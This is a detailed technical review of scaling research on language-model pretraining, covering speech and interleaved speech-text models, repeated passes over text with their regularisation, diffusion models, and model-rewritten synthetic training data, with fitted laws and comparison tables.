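*Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford-led study, compares 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens each, with and without the tokens for voice. Adding the voice tokens lowered the score on a spoken grammar test from 58.6 to 50.9 percent, where guessing gives 50, but raised the score on a test of acoustic details from 67.3 to 70.1 percent. Because the number of tokens was fixed, the model without voice tokens trained on eight times as much audio, which probably explains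 part of its lead in grammar.

Xiaomi's model keeps the detail with less computation. A small network packs every 32 tokens into one unit, so the main model handles only 6.25 units a second, and a second small network unpacks them when the model speaks.

### What it costs to learn from speech alone

Cuervo and Marxer trained over 50 models in five sizes, from 20 million to 823 million parameters, on 2 to 100 speech tokens per parameter. They compared these with Pythia text models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models in three ways. One test was a spoken version of BLiMP, the test of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the other two, the model was given four spoken sentences of a story and had to assign the right fifth sentence a higher probability than a wrong one. The wrong sentence came from a different story in the easier test and was an illogical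 ending to the same story in the harder one.

The losses followed the same kind of scaling law as those of text models. The table compares the fitted constants with an earlier fit for text.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.87 | 521 | 0.35 | 1,488 | 0.35 |
| Speech | 1.73 | 13.9 | 0.25 | 39.8 | 0.24 |

E, A and B depend on how the tokens are defined, so the exponents α and β are the useful values to compare. With these exponents, halving the data penalty takes about 7 times as much text but about 18 times as much speech. As with text, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. For a budget of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the optimum under the speech law is about 155 speech tokens per parameter. At six speech tokens to one text token, that equals about 26 text tokens per parameter, not far from the usual 20.

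Test scores also followed power laws, at least until they approached their ceiling. If Q is the score and C the compute, then

Q ∝ C^γ

For grammar, γ is 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times the compute multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066, or about 1.16, which would raise a score of 60 percent to 70 percent. A speech model needs about 1,400 times the compute (10^(0.066/0.021) = 10^3.14) for the same improvement.

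| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Ratio | Speech compute to match 10 times the text compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.14 | 1,400 times |
| Ending from another story | 0.039 | 0.025 | 1.56 | 36 times |
| Illogical ending | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2.7 | 500 times |

The ratio is an exponent, so the gap widens with scale. An improvement that takes 100 times as much compute with text would take almost 2 million times as much with speech.

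The best speech model scored 61.3 percent on grammar, while the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 80.0 percent. If the power law continued to hold, closing that gap would take about 300,000 times the compute, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. At the recommended split of compute between model size and training data, the model would need about 66 trillion speech tokens. That is about a billion hours of audio, ten times Xiaomi's collection.

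This extrapolation is very long and could be wrong in either direction. Cuervo and Marxer expect real progress to be slower than their fits predict, because scores level off near the maximum. Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, suspect that the compute estimate is too high, because the experiment used the same training settings for every budget, which usually hurts the larger runs.

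The audio was also far from everyday talk. Audiobooks made up a third of the hours and machine-read stories almost half, and much of the rest was speeches. Ramapuram and colleagues, at Apple, used conversational recordings from public sources, which are closer to everyday talk. Their models work without tokens and use diffusion, a method common in image generators that trains a model to recover a signal from noise. They started with 7 million hours of English and ten compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP. As compute grew, most automatic ratings of sound quality soon came close to those of real recordings, while the match to the sound patterns of real English kept improving slowly.

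They then trained a model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of speech. It produces expressive conversations with several speakers in several languages, but the talk doesn't stay coherent for long. The team concluded that making speech-only models bigger is impractical with current compute and recordings, unless someone finds a better way to represent speech. They suggest that the causes include the low information density of speech and the lack of any spoken equivalent of Wikipedia.

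The three studies reached different results on how the best number of tokens per parameter changes with scale. Cuervo and Marxer found it roughly constant. Manakul and colleagues, who trained 64 models, project a rise from 13 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 58 at 10²³. In Apple's diffusion models, the number falls as scale increases. Each team divides sound into different units, so a rule from one kind of speech model may not apply to another.

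### Stories read by a machine

Cuervo and Marxer suspected that their models were learning little common sense because of the audio they were trained on. In an audiobook, a cause may come pages before its effect, but the models could process only about a dozen sentences at a time. Many speech recognition datasets consist of fragments too short to contain any plot.

So they had software read aloud TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, which made 72,000 hours of speech. Models of every size did better on both story tests after training on this speech than after training on the same number of tokens from audiobooks. The same synthetic voice had read the training stories and the tests, so the team made another version of the test with different voices. The advantage remained.

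A later comparison supports mixing real and synthetic speech. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) trained one model on real recordings, one on machine-read stories and one on both. On the easier story test, read by four unfamiliar voices, the models scored 78.9, 72.4 and 81.7 percent respectively. The model trained only on machine-read stories probably adapted too closely to their single synthetic voice.

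### Mixing speech and text

Maimon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether text makes speech models improve faster. They started from Qwen2.5, a family of text models, and trained them partly on passages that switch between text and speech, a method called interleaving. For example, the model might get "the cat" as text, the next few words as speech tokens, and "the mat" as text again. To continue the sentence, it has to connect the sound of words with what it has already learned about them from text. A third of the training tokens were interleaved, a third were speech only and a third were text only.

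This changed the best balance between model size and training data. With 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4.2 billion tokens, less than one per parameter. Under the scaling law for speech-only models, the best choice would be 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens. A large text model has already learned the language, so it needs much less new data to learn how it sounds.

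A separate improvement shortens the token sequences. Cuervo and Marxer had tried merging common runs of tokens into single tokens, which cut the number of tokens by 42 percent but made the models do worse on the tests. In *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025), Lee, Cho and colleagues used tokens that each cover about one syllable, which gives about four a second, nearly as few as in a transcript. With the same audio and the same half-billion-parameter starting model, training took 3 hours instead of 8.5.

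| Model | Speech training tokens (billions) | Grammar (%) | Ending from another story (%) | Illogical ending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer, speech only | 82 | 61.3 | 78.0 | 56.7 |
| Lee and colleagues, HuBERT tokens | 6.0 | 57.0 | 79.6 | 57.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, syllable tokens | 1.2 | 60.6 | 80.2 | 58.9 |
| Maimon and colleagues, interleaved, 7 billion parameters | 15 | 59.8 | 88.3 | 66.7 |
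| Pythia, text only, 6.9 billion parameters | none | 80.0 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

Text helped the models follow a story, but it didn't improve spoken grammar, and every speech model is still well behind Pythia. The token counts also understate how much data the models that started from text needed, because they leave out the trillions of text tokens used to train the starting model. Some of the story scores also depend on the familiar voice. Maimon and colleagues' model scored 66.7 percent on the harder story test, but only 60.3 percent with four new voices. Speech generated from the syllable tokens was about twice as hard for a separate language model to predict, which suggests that it was less fluent.

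A model trained from scratch can transcribe speech better than one that starts from a text model. Manakul and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, 95 percent of them from speech recordings and their transcripts. The model trained from scratch got 7.0 percent of words wrong when transcribing speech, and the one that started from a text model got 17.3 percent wrong. But the model trained from scratch never caught up on written tests of vocabulary and common sense.

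### Apple's ten million hours

Udandarao and colleagues, also at Apple, studied which recordings and methods of mixing speech with text work best for answering spoken questions. Their model started from a text model and has 3.8 billion parameters, including the part that turns sound into tokens. Its speech training data came from more than 10 million hours of web audio, interleaved with transcripts. In the test, the model heard general-knowledge questions and chose among four written answers, so guessing scores 25 percent.

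Switching between sound and text about every 5 seconds instead of every 19 raised the average from 37.6 to 40.7 percent. The team then added two kinds of synthetic speech. The first was 4.6 million hours of text from informative websites, read aloud by software. The second was 0.9 million hours of questions found on web pages and GPT-4o's answers to them, also read aloud by software.

| Speech training data | Web questions (%) | Trivia (%) | Llama questions (%) | Average (%) |
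|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web audio only | 42.7 | 32.2 | 47.3 | 40.7 |
| Web audio and informative pages read aloud | 43.4 | 29.2 | 52.0 | 41.5 |
| Web audio and spoken questions and answers | 42.7 | 34.7 | 66.3 | 47.9 |

Nearly all of the gain from 40.7 to 47.9 comes from the third set, which has only about 300 questions. The team looked for test questions that had leaked into the synthetic question-and-answer data and found almost none. More likely, the model got used to the question-and-answer format. Adding both kinds of synthetic speech gave only 42.1 percent, so the proportions matter, and the team didn't work out the best ones.

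The web audio also covers a narrow range of subjects. Udandarao and colleagues had a classifier sort 5,000 samples from each dataset into 24 subjects. The web audio was largely about entertainment, sport and fitness, religion and social life, with very little about science, health, education or finance, which the synthetic speech covered. Private conversation would probably be just as lopsided, though recordings of work calls might add some health and finance.

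The largest improvement came from training the model to predict only the text, with the sound used only as input. With the team's other improvements in place, this raised the average from 42.4 to 51.8 percent. Small models seem to have trouble learning to produce speech and answer questions at the same time.

### What a transcript leaves out

In the invented dinner conversation, one speaker says "Thursday." and the other answers "Thursday!" Only the tone of voice makes the second a complaint, and speech recognition software may well transcribe both the same way. Laughter, sighs and hesitation have no good spelling. Transcripts also usually leave out how long pauses last and when one speaker starts talking over another, which a voice assistant needs to know to judge when to speak.

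Audio training does teach models to use some of this. Xiaomi's model, trained on over 100 million hours of audio, could say one speaker's words in another's voice, change the emotion or speed of a sentence, and remove background noise when given 16 examples. According to *MiMo-Audio*, the model's scores on voice imitation and speech translation were negligible until about 0.7 trillion tokens of training, then rose sharply.

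Manakul and colleagues found that audio training also matters for translating speech into English. They gave several models with 600 million parameters the same further training, then scored their translations from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference translation. On Spanish speech, a model with no earlier training scored 3.5, one that started from a text model scored 3.0, and one trained earlier on English audio and text scored 13.5. A model whose earlier training also included Spanish audio scored 20.9.

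Timing is harder to learn from ordinary recordings. Apple's diffusion models, for example, train on a single track, so overlapping voices are blended. The tokens also matter, and the tokenizer in *MOSS-Speech* was trained only on speech recognition, which favours the words over the voice.

### Text scores before and after

If sound taught a model general knowledge or reasoning, its scores on written tests should rise after speech training. They have usually fallen.

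| Model | Written test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiritLM, a 2024 model from Meta | Exam in 57 subjects | 45.3 | 36.9 |
| *MOSS-Speech*, all parameters trained from the start | Exam in 57 subjects | 76.6 | 61.0 |
| *MOSS-Speech*, text parameters frozen at first | Exam in 57 subjects | 76.6 | 66.5–68.8 |
| Maimon and colleagues, largest model | Illogical story ending | 75.1 | 72.5 |
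| Udandarao and colleagues | Exam in 57 subjects | 62.2 | 67.3 |
| Udandarao and colleagues | School mathematics | 47.1 | 71.9 |

The MOSS-Speech developers reduced the damage in two ways. They gave speech and text separate final layers, because the model's representations of a spoken sentence and its written version became more similar through the lower layers and less similar near the top. They also kept the text model's parameters fixed during the first stage of training, while new parts learned to handle speech. The model still lost 8 to 10 points on the exam.

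Apple's model is the exception, but text made up 60 percent of its training mix. Podcasts about sport and entertainment are unlikely to have produced a 25-point gain in school mathematics, so the gain probably came mostly from the text. Half of the 7.6 trillion tokens used to train Xiaomi's model were also text, and its developers describe the loss in written ability as minor.

A model can carry over much of its written knowledge to speech. Xiaomi's developers used software to read exam questions in 34 subjects aloud. Their model answered 72.5 percent correctly when both question and answer were written, and 69.1 percent when both were spoken. It writes parts of its answer as text while it speaks, which helps. MOSS-Speech, which replies in speech without generating any text along the way, answered 45.2 percent of one set of trivia questions correctly in writing but only 28.8 percent in speech.

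None of this rules out a small general benefit from audio. To find one, a developer would have to train two copies of a text model on the same new text, give only one of them the recordings as well, and compare their scores on written tests. None of these teams reports that comparison.

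## How much is gained by training on the same text again?

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again, and the first few passes help nearly as much as fresh text. By most estimates, four passes over a dataset help as much as one pass over 3.2 to 3.8 times as much new text. Researchers disagree about how much further passes help. Estimates of the maximum benefit of repetition range from the equivalent of about 5 times the original text to about 25 times, and most of the experiments used thousands of times less text than developers of large models do.

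### The law for repeated text

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. They trained some models only on new text and others on the same total number of tokens, made up of several passes over a smaller sample. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

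To turn such results into a law, the team assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the one before. If a model reads U unique tokens once and then repeats them R times, the effective data is

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

A smooth approximation of this sum is easier to work with:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)), where R* = (1 − δ)/δ

In the Chinchilla formula, D′ then takes the place of D. The fit gave R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the previous one. Four passes are three repetitions, and

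D′ = U + 15.4U × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7U

Sixteen passes over a text are worth one pass over 10.6 times as much fresh text, and fifty passes are worth one pass over 15.8 times as much. As R grows, the exponential term vanishes and D′ approaches 16.4U, so repetition is never worth more than about 16 times the original text.

Scores on 19 language tasks followed the same pattern. Models with 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 55 billion tokens in total, averaged 20.9 with one pass through the text, 20.6 with four, 19.2 with fourteen and 14.1 with forty-four. On this scale, 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

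The ceiling of 16 is much less certain than the value of the early passes. The law also discounts extra parameters when a model is too large for its text, and the two discounts can partly substitute for each other. When the team dropped the discount on parameters, R* fell to 2.9, which implies a ceiling of about 4. When they fitted the exact sum instead of the approximation, the ceiling was about 96, with a slightly better fit. They also left out most of the runs in which more passes raised the loss, reasoning that a developer would stop training before that point.

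### Memorising and how to discourage it

Those omitted runs show overfitting. After enough passes, a model can predict a passage from memory, so its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. Developers counter this with regularisation, meaning penalties that discourage memorising. The usual one is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if many passages keep pushing it up.

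In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. With 200 million tokens and the standard weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the text made a 300-million-parameter model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models did best with about 30 times the standard weight decay and 8 passes. With those settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

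By extrapolation, the team estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model under standard settings. Reaching 3.43 with the standard settings would take 2.3 times as much text. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble, lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, equivalent to using 5.2 times as much text. Without extrapolation, the best single model matched standard training on 2.1 times as much text, and an ensemble of five matched it on 3.75 times as much. The team found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

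The gains take a lot of compute. Training a model with 1.4 billion parameters for eight passes over 200 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 1,100 times as much as training on that much text under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. An ensemble of five models takes at least five times as much.

Strong weight decay may also matter less for a model that has already been trained on a lot of text. When Kim and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text, weight decay didn't help. Repeated passes raised the average score on three mathematics tests by only 1.3 points, to 35.8 percent. An ensemble of eight models reached 40.6 percent, slightly better than one model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the collection.

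### Large models lose more when text is scarce

Because the Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited text, it predicts that doubling the text lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, tuning the weight decay and number of passes each time. The benefit of extra text grew with model size. A small model can't absorb everything in even a modest dataset, so more text hardly helps it, while a large model has the capacity to learn more.

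Their law, called SoftQ, puts both limits inside one bracket:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how sharply the loss changes from being limited by model size to being limited by the amount of text. Xu and colleagues fitted SoftQ to their results for 100 to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.033 for the 2023 law. SoftQ also gave the best fit to Kim and colleagues' results.

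However, the fitted law is unreliable for much larger datasets. For an infinitely large model, it reduces to 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, where U is apparently in billions of tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, that gives a loss of 0.84, less than half the unavoidable minimum of 1.82 given by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the Chinchilla formula and added a term for overfitting. They count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then charge for the repetition:

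L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty in the formula grows with the number of repetitions and with the parameters per unique token. Hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters were trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. The formula explained 95 percent of the variation among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58 percent for the 2023 law for effective data. A version with four fitted constants in the last term explained 99 percent.

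The team then used each law to predict the best way to train on 500 million unique tokens with 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trained the models.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 0.7 billion | 10 | 3.02 |
| 2023 law for repeated text | 0.95 billion | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised training smaller models for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the difference to constants that the 2023 study took from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among the 2023 study's own single-pass runs. Refitted constants explained 99 percent, and with them the 2023 law also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

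Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent, from 0.023 to 0.007, which supports Kim and colleagues' finding. But it raised the loss in single-pass training at every compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens, strong weight decay became worthwhile at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 170 times the compute the 20-token rule gives for that text.

### Diffusion models and hidden words

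A diffusion language model learns to predict a random share of hidden tokens in a passage from the visible tokens on both sides, instead of predicting each token from the ones before it. To write, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several rounds. A passage of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of hidden tokens, so the model almost never trains on the same pattern twice.

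Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that diffusion models gain more from repeated text than ordinary language models do. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, of which 0.5 to 96 billion were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model finished with higher scores on coding tests. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reached a similar conclusion.

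Diffusion models' advantage depends on repeating the text many times. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that in a single pass a diffusion model needs 2 to 5 times as much text as an ordinary model with the same compute. From a fit to more than 21,000 runs, they estimate that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss rose. That figure is an extrapolation, and some of those passes may add almost nothing even if they don't raise the loss.

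Two studies suggest that the hidden tokens work mainly as regularisation. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. On six tests, a diffusion model averaged 48.1 percent and an ordinary one 46.8. An ordinary model trained on partly hidden input scored 48.0, nearly all of the gain. Ordinary models with stronger regularisation did better still, scoring 50.0 with a weight decay of 0.5 and 51.3 with dropout, which switches off random values inside the network during training.

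Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to the diffusion results, which came from models trained with the standard weight decay. They trained both kinds of model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million tokens.

| Model | Loss, standard weight decay | Loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's lead disappears when both models have strong weight decay. The diffusion model's slightly higher loss in the last column doesn't prove that it is worse, because the method gives only an upper limit on that loss. The comparison used a hundredth as much text as Ni and colleagues' coding experiment, which nobody appears to have repeated with strong weight decay.

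Hiding tokens still lowered the loss when combined with weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses together. The gain was 0.006 for their smallest model and 0.03 for their largest, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text, but each step takes roughly twice the compute.

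The test scores are less convincing. The biggest improvement was on yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45.1 to 55.3 percent, starting below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Training with some parameters at zero

Another way to slow memorising is to use only some of the parameters at a time. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, kept a fixed share of the model's parameters at zero. During training, they repeatedly zeroed the smallest active parameters and brought others back at random, which spread the learning over more of them. They trained 500 models, equivalent to ordinary models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, on 0.5 to 2.6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes, then checked their law on models equivalent to 7.7 billion parameters.

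The fitted R* rose from 4.4 for ordinary models to 6.9 for models with half their parameters set to zero. For 1.3 billion unique tokens, the law also predicts that a model with 0.68 billion active parameters would match the best ordinary model, which has 2.6 billion, using about an eighth of the compute. That estimate counts only operations on active parameters, and current hardware and software save much less in practice.

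Mixtures of experts, such as DeepSeek-V4, use only some of their parameters at a time and seem to cope badly with repetition. Ni and colleagues trained one with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, for 96 passes over a billion tokens. It did worse than ordinary models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. The experiment used standard weight decay, so stronger regularisation might narrow the gap, but none of these studies tested mixtures of experts with strong weight decay. Such a test would be useful to developers of the largest open models.

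### From billions of tokens to trillions

The next table compares the experiments with the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model.

| Study | Largest model (billions of parameters) | Most unique tokens (billions) | DeepSeek's total is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 | 178 | 190 times |
| Ni and colleagues on repeated text | 8 | 96 | 340 times |
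| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 | 6 | 5,500 times |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.6 | 3 | 11,000 times |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.9 | 2.6 | 13,000 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.6 | 21,000 times |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.4 | 83,000 times |

Even these figures overstate the scale at which the studies tested repetition, since the largest datasets were mostly used for single-pass runs. Lovelace and colleagues, for example, fitted their overfitting term to runs with at most 800 million unique tokens.

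Several of the studies fitted the 2023 formula to their own runs, so their values of R* can be compared. The last three columns are calculated from R*.

| Fit | R* | Value of 4 passes | Value of 16 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Same 2023 experiments, refitted by Lovelace and colleagues | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
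| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, ordinary models | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, half the parameters at zero | 6.9 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

Villalobos and colleagues assume that repetition can multiply the stock of text by at most 5, which is within the ceiling in every row of the table. Reaching a factor of 5 takes about 6 passes with the 2023 constant and 11 or 12 with the lowest one. If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, the lowest ceiling postpones a shortage by 1.9 years and the highest by 3.7, compared with training on everything once. A 1.3-fold gain, such as from hiding tokens, postpones it by about four months.

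All of this assumes that the laws hold at a much larger scale, where Lovelace and colleagues' own formulas give opposite results. With 100 trillion unique tokens, the 20-token rule requires a model with 5 trillion parameters. Under the simple formula, a second pass adds about 0.001 to the loss through overfitting, while the Chinchilla data penalty falls from 0.016 to 0.012, so repetition helps. Under the version with four constants, which fits the small models better, the second pass adds 0.04, so training on the web twice would be worse than training on it once.

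The simple formula fits the largest run in the 2023 study better than the longer formula does. That run made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its measured overfitting penalty was 0.011 (0.5 percent of a loss of about 2.2). The simple formula predicts 0.014 and the longer one 0.038. But 44 billion tokens is less than a two-thousandth of the 100 trillion in the example.

Whether strong weight decay helps also depends on how scarce text is. In Lovelace and colleagues' two examples, it began to help at about 130 to 170 times the compute that the 20-token rule calls for. If that ratio held for larger models, a run with Grok 4's estimated compute would benefit from it with about 3 trillion unique tokens or fewer. With that much compute, a developer limited to the 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text would benefit, while one with tens of trillions of web tokens would not.

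Developers also tend to repeat only their scarcest material, while these experiments mostly repeated the whole dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repeating 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. A law for whole datasets may therefore overestimate the gain from repeating a small collection many times.

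## Can text written by models replace human text?

Text written by models can make a limited supply of human text go several times further, provided the human text stays in the training data. In experiments on small models, adding rewritten versions of the available documents was worth 3 to 9 times as much as training on the same documents repeatedly. The gain seems to shrink as models grow, but researchers disagree about how fast.

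Synthetic text reaches a training set in different ways. In rewriting, a model turns a human document into another form, such as a list of questions and answers. In generation, a model writes a new document from a short prompt. Developers also train on machine-written text by accident, because crawlers collect it along with other text on the web.

### Rewriting a web page

The developer gives each human document to a language model, called the generator, with an instruction such as "rewrite this as a table". The developer then trains another model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. For example, a generator might restate a fact from the earlier passage on Lake Baikal as a question about the lake's greatest depth and the answer, 1,642 metres.

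Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting text with models. For each method, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewrites and half FineWeb pages with top scores for educational value. They then averaged the model's scores on 12 tests.

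| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top-scoring FineWeb pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best human text tested | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical problems with solutions | 15.3 |

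Rewriting web pages as encyclopedic prose helped models less than rewriting them as material to work through. Some of the gain may come from practice with the test format, since rewriting pages as tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered scores on tests of everyday common sense.

Small models were good enough to generate training text. A generator with 270 million parameters was too weak, but increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion brought no consistent gain, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. Variety in the generated text mattered more than how well the generator followed instructions. One generator started 7,619 of 10,000 mathematical rewrites with the same word. Another left almost a third of its solutions incomplete, but its text was more varied and trained better models. The team used this second generator to write 486 billion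 tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours. An earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter generator needed about 352,000 chip-hours for 400 billion tokens.

Rewriting can also make poor pages useful. The team rewrote the pages with the lowest educational scores as tutorials, then replaced half of the top-scoring pages with them. The average rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Villalobos and colleagues count only about a fifth of web text as usable in their forecast, so rewriting might make some of the rest usable.

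### How much of the mix should be rewritten?

Rewrites worked worse without human text. Training on tutorials alone scored 12.3, against 14.3 for the half-and-half mixture with human text. Niklaus and colleagues got the best results with 60 to 80 percent rewrites. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models at Meta for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and found that about 30 percent worked best.

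The gap probably arises because Niklaus and colleagues measured test scores, while Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They estimate that the best share levels off at 32 percent for predicting general web text and at 77 percent for answering questions, and reaches 100 percent for code and mathematics.

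Their scaling law keeps the size and data penalties of the Chinchilla formula, but lets the unavoidable loss E depend on the share of rewrites, R. It also charges for the rewriting:

C = 6ND + 4N_g·R·D

N_g is the generator's size. The generator uses about two operations per parameter to read each source token and two more to write each rewritten token. If it is as large as the model in training, each rewritten token takes 10 operations per parameter instead of 6. A small generator adds almost no compute when the model in training is large, which is why the best share of rewrites rises with compute, from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 percent at 10²².

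### What rewrites are worth in human text

Kang and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture containing one third model-rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on plain Common Crawl text. Their human text was unfiltered, so a good filter would probably have achieved part of that gain.

Yu and Xiong tested real scarcity in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026). They gave most models a tenth of the text that the 20-token rule calls for. They trained each model until it stopped improving, adjusted the generator to produce text that the model could still learn from, and repeated the cycle. They also penalized the generator for departing from its source. For each method, the table gives the amount of fresh human text that would produce the same average score on nine tests if a model trained on it once.

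| Model size (billions of parameters) | Human text on hand (billions of tokens) | Value when repeated | Value with rewrites added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 34.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 67.6 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 57.4 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 21.8 | 73.9 |

If rewriting kept its lead over repetition in the largest models, it would postpone a shortage by another 1.4 to 2.5 years. The equivalents look more impressive than the scores behind them, because a model this small needs a great deal of extra text to gain a few points. In the second row, rewriting raised the average by 3.5 points, from 46.8 to 50.3 percent. The gains stopped after about three rounds of adjusting the generator.

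### Where the gains stop

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, expect rewriting to fail in large models. They treat each rewritten or repeated token as a fraction η of a fresh one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηS)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens and S the number of rewritten or repeated ones. As S grows, η falls, and ηS approaches a ceiling of R* times D. R* was a constant in the 2023 law for repeated text, but here it shrinks as the model grows and as the number of fresh tokens per parameter rises. The next table gives R* at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, calculated from the fitted constants. A value of 4 means the method can add at most the equivalent of four times the original text.

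| Model size | R* for repetition | R* for rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 94 million parameters | 8.5 | 8 |
| 600 million (the largest they trained) | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Rewriting helps more when fresh text is scarce. With 2 fresh tokens per parameter instead of 20, it could still double the value of the text for a model of 7 billion parameters. The law also looks too pessimistic for models larger than those Qin and colleagues trained. Under the law, rewriting could multiply the value of the text by about 6 for Yu and Xiong's largest model. They measured a factor of 18, although they used test scores and Qin and colleagues used loss.

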